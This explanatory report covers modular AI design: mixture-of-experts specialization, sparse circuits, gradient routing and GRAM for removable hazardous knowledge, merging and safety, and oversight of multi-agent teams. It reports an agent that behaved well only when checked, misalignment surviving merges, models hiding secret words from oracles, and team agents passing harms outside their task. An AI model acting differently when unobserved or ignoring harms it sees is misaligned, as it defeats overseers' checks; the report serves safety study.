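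Wang, Xu and colleagues also disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. The model depends on these experts, but the researchers did not disable other, equally active experts for comparison, so the test can't show that the committee has a special function.

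Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that routing also depends on which model wrote the text. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoEs. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as one model's solutions to different problems.

In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for an exam question and an article about Wimbledon until it began to answer. Keeping only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised the loss on answers substantially. An expert that seems unnecessary while the model processes a prompt can therefore be essential when it generates an answer, so an explanation based on prompts alone may be badly wrong.

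### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconcile much of this evidence in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by examining individual neurons within the experts. They scored every expert neuron in six MoEs by how much it added to its layer's output, including the effect of the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each of nine kinds of text. The selected sets overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples of the same kind of text, but by only 15 to 24% between different kinds.

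Neurons that mattered for only one kind of text were concentrated in a minority of the experts, and the router tended to send that kind of text to those experts. The same experts also contained neurons for other subjects, so a router can favour an expert when the text is mathematical even though much of that expert handles other subjects.

The researchers removed a domain's top neurons and found that the model relied on them. In another test, they removed half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used eleven kinds of text to choose which neurons to keep, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell to 0.61 out of 100. When they used only five kinds, all from tasks that require the model to write something, it scored 63.41. Both versions kept the same number of neurons, so the difference came from which ones they kept.

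Removing a single expert can also have a specific effect. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. In many models, though, other experts can partly compensate for the missing one. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) notes that experts may receive different tokens and still learn similar functions, so it measures specialization by how much the loss rises when one expert is missing. In small MoEs with 128 experts, this increase more than doubled when training repeated the data 32 times instead of using it once. The same paper finds that MoEs overfit more than dense models to repeated data, so stronger specialization isn't always a sign of a better model.

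### How the router shapes its experts

In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026), Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva explain how the router's weights for an expert come to match the expert's own weights. The router gives expert i the score r_i · x for a token x. If the token goes to that expert, the gradients for r_i and for each row of the expert's input weights are multiples of x. Over training, r_i and these rows therefore each become weighted sums of the tokens the expert received.

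The researchers confirmed in three large MoEs that higher router scores go with stronger activity inside the chosen expert. They also ran a causal test on OLMoE, keeping the choice of experts fixed but removing the part of each expert's input along r_i. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss at least 1.6 times as much as removing a typical direction taken from the expert's own weights.

Experts and routers can thus specialize together, but this process doesn't reward categories that people would recognize. The router groups tokens by the similarity of their internal representations. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding those representations.

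Load balancing can also weaken the match. The standard balancing loss depends on the router's scores for all experts, so every token changes the router weights r_j even for experts that didn't process it. Ahrac and colleagues trained two MoEs with 1 billion parameters, one with this loss and one with a gradual correction like DeepSeek's b_i. Across three layers, the average cosine similarity between different experts' router weights was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the correction.

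More similar router weights don't necessarily make the experts more alike. Suppose two experts have router weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training adds (1, 1) to both. The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.8. The scores for a token (3, 1) change from 3 and 1 to 7 and 5, so the first expert still leads by 2. The model with the balancing loss also had a penalty on large router scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

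The researchers then replaced the learned router with a running average of the tokens each expert had received, to test how much of what a router does is summarize its experts' past inputs. Lower perplexity, the exponential of the loss, means better predictions.

| Routing method | Perplexity in training | Busiest expert's load above average |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router with balancing loss | 15.09 | 53% |
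| Learned router with gradual correction | 15.01 | 8% |
| Running averages with gradual correction | 15.40 | 4% |

The running averages gave only 2.6% higher perplexity than the better of the two learned routers, so an expert's router weights largely summarize its typical input. The two learned routers differed in perplexity by only 0.5%, so the large change in their geometry had little effect on prediction.

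The number of texts over which a developer balances the load probably matters more for specialization. If a small batch contains only chemistry articles and the loss requires every expert to process an equal share of it, the router has to spread chemistry over all the experts, and no chemistry expert can form. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), early MoEs such as OpenMoE had this problem. Qwen3 balances over much larger batches and DeepSeek-V3 uses gradual corrections, which leaves their experts freer to specialize. EMO, the MoE with removable groups of experts, also relies on balancing over many documents.

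Joint training can also prevent a design from making routing more selective as intended. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) tried formulas that can give one of two selected experts a weight of exactly zero. With one formula, the router learned scores so close together that only 0.05% of tokens had an expert with zero weight. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the training recipe, not the type of router, determined how coherent the experts' topics were.

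### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can also train models to be easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. An MoE, by contrast, skips whole experts but has almost no zero weights inside them.

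The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. A model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was removed, but it performed much worse when only the circuit was removed.

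The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a unit that copies information between tokens, then carries the type of quotation mark to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had yet seen is unusually strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

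A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as a dense model of similar ability. The researchers have not yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to reach frontier ability. Some parts still respond to several concepts, and interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day. As a possible way around the compute requirement, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with translations between the two at each layer. In two small tests, changing a readable feature in the sparse model shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction.

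*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It finds that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models.

Training can also reward separation between experts, with much less downside. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) adds an objective that pushes an MoE to use different experts for different classes of text. In models with 15 billion parameters, randomly reassigning the router's weights among experts did more damage than in an ordinary MoE, so the experts had become less interchangeable. EMO's training also made groups of experts separable with little downside. But both methods mainly show that the experts differ, and a person still has to work out what each one does.

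### Messages between models

In a multi-model system, the developer can usually read what one model sends to another. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, argues that separate modules for vision, sound and language, with explicit connections between them, would make a system's reasoning easier to inspect. The supporting experiment used only one language model. It divided the model's internal representations by subject and found more stable features, but it didn't test whether messages between modules explain a decision.

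A developer can locate some errors by reading a log of the messages between agents. Suppose a research agent sends a purchasing agent a message that a supplier is reliable because its accounts are sound, and the purchasing agent places an order. If the accounts show heavy losses, the developer knows that the research agent made the mistake. If the developer changes the message to "unreliable" and the order still goes through, the purchasing agent wasn't relying on the message. The developer could run neither check on a single network that did both jobs without writing anything down.

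But the message doesn't show why the research agent reached its conclusion. The agent may have relied on a famous company name and cited the accounts as a plausible reason. To find out, the developer would have to change the name and the accounts separately and rerun the agent each time. A monolithic model needs the same kind of test. The message may also leave out much of what its sender knew, including the real cause of the decision. Developers can also get written intermediate steps without separately trained specialists, by calling one model several times.

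Sparse connections within a single network have helped most with explanation so far, but they require far too much compute for large models. Sparse routing may make neurons somewhat easier to interpret without extra compute, though studying neurons explains what an MoE does better than studying whole experts. Training parts separately lets a developer reliably know which data shaped each part, which helps with questions about ownership and deletion, but each specialist is still an ordinary network with superposition inside it.

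## Evidence on restricting, removing and overseeing capabilities

Knowing which data shaped each part of a system can also help people control it, that is, limit what it can do, correct its faults, update it and stop it.

| Design | Limit an ability | Correct or update | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic model | Train it to refuse, or filter what it reads and writes | Train the whole model further, then retest it | Shut down one model |
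| Merged or distilled specialists | As for a monolithic model | Retrain one specialist, then merge or distil again | Shut down one model |
| Separately trained experts behind a router | Disable or delete an expert | Replace an expert and adjust the router | Shut down one model or one expert |
| Multi-model system | Withhold a model, a tool or a permission | Replace one model, then retest how it works with the others | Shut down every model and cancel unfinished work |

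The last column applies only to systems that the developer runs. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a lasting limit has to be in the weights before release. Researchers therefore measure how much of an ability a method removes and how much further training it takes to restore that ability.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, a text about viruses changes parameters throughout the network, so there is no separate virology part to delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) confined these changes to a chosen region. The method multiplies the gradients passing back through certain layers by a mask that depends on the text. Where the mask is 1, learning proceeds as usual, and where it is 0, the text has no influence by that path.

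To remove an ability, the researchers add neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch, directing what it learns from the chosen text towards those neurons. They then delete the neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text, which repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They targeted stories that mentioned trees or forests, about a fifth of the data. They compared the result with data filtering, which trains a new model without those stories, and with RMU, a standard method that fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its internal representation of a subject.

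When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did. They attribute this to "absorption", in which the extra neurons learn about forests from labelled stories and then also help to predict the unlabelled ones, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn from. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when the researchers routed more data. When they labelled every forest story, filtering resisted relearning best, and gradient routing matched RMU only after they corrected for its general decline in performance.

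A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the model's general ability. After a short round of training on web text to repair the model, and retraining on two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on web text. Some selective removal therefore remained, and it extended beyond the 20 routed words, although retraining on two texts is a very light test of relearning.

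Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. In a toy game, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid could finish at a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted it to finish at diamonds, but they could check which one it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could detect when. Ordinary reward training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when the researchers could check and headed for nearby ghosts when they couldn't. With gradient routing, one part of the network learned to reach each target, and the researchers ran only the diamond part. With checks on 5% of the squares, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods with 30%.

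### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme, applied the mask directly to the parameters:

θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ g)

Here g is the gradient, η is the step size, m holds a 0 or a 1 for each parameter, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If a general weight has a gradient of 0.4, a reserved weight has a gradient of 0.2, and η is 0.1, training on a biology text leaves the general weight unchanged and lowers the reserved weight by 0.02.

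| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The method in the second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less harm than in the earlier method.

To measure how much of the target subject leaks into the general weights, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and then removed Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

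In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. After removing biology, they trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model from which nothing had been removed.

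| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, and restoring the knowledge would take about two-thirds of that amount, compared with a tenth for RMU. The method also slightly weakened the model's general performance, by the equivalent of losing 5 to 6% of the training compute. That weakness may account for some of the slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues started from filtered models with equally weak general performance, the difference disappeared in the later stages.

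The masked model predicted biology worse than either filtered model, yet it kept more medicine and chemistry than the model that had never seen those subjects. This is an advantage over filtering, which forces a developer with imperfect labels to choose between leaving some biology in the training data and removing useful subjects.

### Several models from one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives each restricted subject its own small module of extra neurons in every layer, beside a large core that always runs. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, so four modules give 16 versions of the model. A vetted laboratory could use a version with the virology module while the public version runs without it.

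The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They report a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. It doesn't mean 60% of the virology remains, because much of the early progress on any subject comes from learning the language.

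The main GRAM experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a subject's module reduced ability in that subject about as much as never training on it. GRAM used no more compute than an ordinary training run, while training five filtered models (one with no restricted subject and four with one each) would have taken five times as much. However, GRAM's four modules add almost 200 million parameters to store.

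This experiment also compares joint with separate training. In one alternative, the researchers trained the core without the restricted subjects, froze it, and then trained a separate adapter for each subject. With complete labels, the separate adapters did as well as GRAM at both keeping and removing abilities. Two differences appeared in harder conditions:

- Switching on all four of GRAM's modules did no harm, but adding up all four adapters made the model worse on every subject.
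- When half the data had no labels, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the adapters and filtering.

Removable parts therefore don't need to be trained separately, and in these tests training them jointly made them work together better. However, GRAM gives a weaker guarantee than deleting a FlexOlmo expert, because in the 800-million-parameter model about half of the batches from restricted subjects also updated the core.

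The relearning tests were also small, using about half a million tokens per subject compared with 40 million in training. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery from a larger effort, as with filtering. They ran each of the two largest model sizes only once and measured loss, not performance on real tasks. They also don't know whether later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate, because much of what a model would need to know, whether to help design a vaccine or to do harm, is ordinary biology.

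### Removing knowledge after ordinary training

Most existing models have no reserved weights, so developers have to look for the knowledge after it has spread, with poor results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which further training recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had removed. Fine-tuning on an unrelated, harmless task can also bring it back, so a customer could undo the removal by accident.

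A model that relearns little after unlearning may have lost its general ability, so relearning tests need to be paired with a test of general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning tests on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but only because the removal had ruined their general ability.

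Restricting a capability during pretraining helps even when a model has no removable parts. *DETER* (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge, a stand-in for a dangerous subject, throughout the pretraining of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The knowledge was then harder to restore than in models trained on filtered data or models that had it removed after training, and the models kept most of their other abilities. A monolithic model can thus have a durable limit if its developer chooses the limit before training. With GRAM, the developer can choose later and differently for each customer.

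### Whether merging preserves safe behaviour

Developers who merge specialists usually want the result to keep refusing harmful requests. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two safety specialists from a 1-billion-parameter model. One graded medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other refused harmful prompts even when the wording disguised their purpose. The table gives percentages before and after an equal merge.

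| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All three merges kept the refusal skill but lost the finer skill of grading, so a developer who tested only refusals would have approved them. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they didn't directly oppose each other. But the refusal specialist had trained on 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000, and the refusal specialist's weight changes were four to five times as large. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, plain averaging still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE with TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusals fell to 29.2%. Unequal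 data therefore can't be the whole explanation. The experiment used a single pair of small specialists, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Unwanted behaviour can survive merging too. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. The merged models kept 83 to 96% of the broad misbehaviour. An equal merge with a harmless adapter removed almost all of it.

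The original fault, a tendency to give bad medical advice, disappeared more slowly than the broad misbehaviour. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mixture, one model kept 37% of the original fault but 10% of the broad misbehaviour. Someone who tested the merged model only with general questions could easily miss the medical fault.

Zhou and Rodolà also merged activation oracles, which are oversight models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Two oracles trained on different tasks each recovered at most 9.5% of the secret words that other models had learned to hide. The best merge of the two recovered 12.6%, while a single oracle trained on both tasks recovered 23.7%, so merging did not reproduce the auditing skill gained from joint training.

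Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its safer earlier version recovers much of the safety lost in fine-tuning. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) finds that adding the weight changes from safety training to specialist medical and financial models made them much safer, with little or no loss of skill. But in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging instruction-tuned models back towards their untuned bases made them produce more toxic text. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, because the untuned models already had that knowledge.

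These results are consistent if merging mostly moves a model's behaviour towards its partner's. A safe partner then makes the merged model safer, an untuned one makes it less safe, and a fault shared by both partners remains. But the lost grading skill shows that not all behaviour moves equally. Merging also calls for care because the neurons most important for safety overlapped substantially with those most important for other abilities in Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters (*LED-Merging*, 2025). *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a merged model's safety depends heavily on its base model and that testing with a fixed list of prompts can be misleading.

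Doing the safety training after merging is a sensible precaution. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) merges the specialists of a small vision-language model first, then trains the result on harmful requests. It also includes harmless requests that look suspicious, so that the model doesn't refuse too much. The final training and testing then apply to the model that people will use. The developer has to repeat both after every new merge, which reduces the saving from updating one specialist.

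### When two permitted abilities make a prohibited one

Suppose a hospital uses two AI agents. One can read patient records but can't send anything outside the hospital. The other can email suppliers but can't open records. Each passes its own safety test, but if the first can send text to the second, together they can email a patient's record to a supplier, which the hospital forbids.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of case into a theorem. Write cl(A) for everything a system can do if it starts with the abilities in A and combines them in every available way. In the hospital,

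cl({read}) = {read}

cl({email}) = {email}

cl({read, email}) = {read, email, disclose}

Neither of the first two sets contains the forbidden ability, but the third does, so testing the agents separately can't guarantee that the pair is safe. But if everything the combination can do is safe, then everything each part can do alone is also safe, as *Runaway Reaction* (2026) sets out for add-on skills.

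Spera, who works for a company with a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security engineers have known about the problem for decades. The paper found the same structure in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use tasks, where some step needed several earlier results together. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often abilities combine dangerously.

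Testing every pair isn't enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examines updates to the software that connects a model to its tools. On two sets of agent tests, it found groups of three updates that caused a violation together, even though each update and each pair was safe. Ten components form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 1,023 combinations in all. The number of versions to test grows in the same way with removable modules. GRAM's four switches give 16 models, and 20 switches would give more than a million.

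A monolithic model has the same problem, because an agent with permission both to read records and to send email can disclose a record without any help. However, a single agent can be tested as a whole, with the combination present from the start. Such testing still has limits, because people can use several companies' models together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that testing models one at a time is inadequate for judging misuse.

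### Overseeing one model or several

With a multi-model system, the hospital can put a checkpoint between the two agents, such as requiring a person to approve every message that leaves the records agent. It can also remove the other agent's email access while leaving the rest running. Giving each part only the permissions it needs also limits the harm from a single fault. A hospital can get some of these protections with one model by restricting its tools and requiring approval for certain actions, but that model still has access to both the record and the address.

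Dividing work among agents creates its own gaps in oversight. According to *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), agents in a team tend to stay within their assigned tasks even when they observe a harm that they would have tried to prevent if working alone. For example, if one agent writes prescriptions and another checks their format, the second might notice a dangerous dose and pass it because checking doses isn't its job. Following instructions closely is usually a good trait in an agent, and an agent that often exceeded its task would be unsafe in other ways. The fault therefore lies in the division of work, which assigned no agent to check doses.

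*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that teams of agents pursuing a business goal achieve more than single agents but are less aligned. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) likewise argues that the safety constraints of several agents don't simply add up when the agents interact. Many such teams consist of copies of one model, so separate training can't be the cause. A company therefore can't rely on a single model's safety tests when it deploys copies of that model as a team.

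Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a second model used as an inspector tends to approve the mistakes it shares with the first, so adding one helps less than it may seem to. An inspector that uses different evidence, such as a program that checks doses against a table, would be more independent than another language model.

Stopping a team also takes more planning. If the lead agent stops, its worker agents may still be running, with emails queued or orders half placed. Someone must be able to revoke every agent's permissions at once and find out what each has already done. With one model, there is less to track down, but stopping it stops every service that depends on it.

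### How EU rules treat a system built from parts

The European Union's AI Act gives special duties to providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use training compute to help decide which models count as general-purpose. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the threshold is 10²³ operations, along with a condition about what the model produces. Providers of models with systemic risk, for which the Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, have further duties.

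Thresholds based on operation counts favour sparse models. The usual estimate, which is too low, puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training just under the higher threshold. A dense model with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same text, would have needed about 32 times the threshold.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 27*). A company that becomes a provider this way has provider duties only for the modification (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

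This test is hard to apply to merged models. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit for a modification is 10²⁴. A company merges five specialist models built on it, each of which took 3 × 10²³ operations of extra training. The merge itself takes almost no compute, so the company is far below the limit if only the merge counts. If the training of all five specialists counts too, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁴ and the company is above the limit. The company's duties for the same weights could therefore depend on whose training the regulator includes.

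Orrick reports that later training by the original provider, including fine-tuning for specialisation, is always part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. On that reading, a developer that trains five specialists from its own model doesn't take on obligations for five new models. If several organisations build a model together, as FlexOlmo's design allows, the consortium may be the provider, though Freshfields notes that this depends on the case.

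According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the company that made a model keeps the duties for the model, while the company that builds it into a product takes on the duties for the system. This division is clear enough for a product with one model, but less clear for a product with several. If the hospital's two agents came from different companies, each company could show that its own model had passed its tests. The company that connected the agents would have to answer for the leak, perhaps without enough access to either model to find the cause.

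Specialist models can also fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. Bird & Bird gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which doesn't count as general-purpose however much compute it took. A product could cover a wide range of tasks by combining many such models, without containing a general-purpose one. Specialist language models are less likely to fall outside these rules, because a coding model built from a general one can usually still write letters and answer questions about history.
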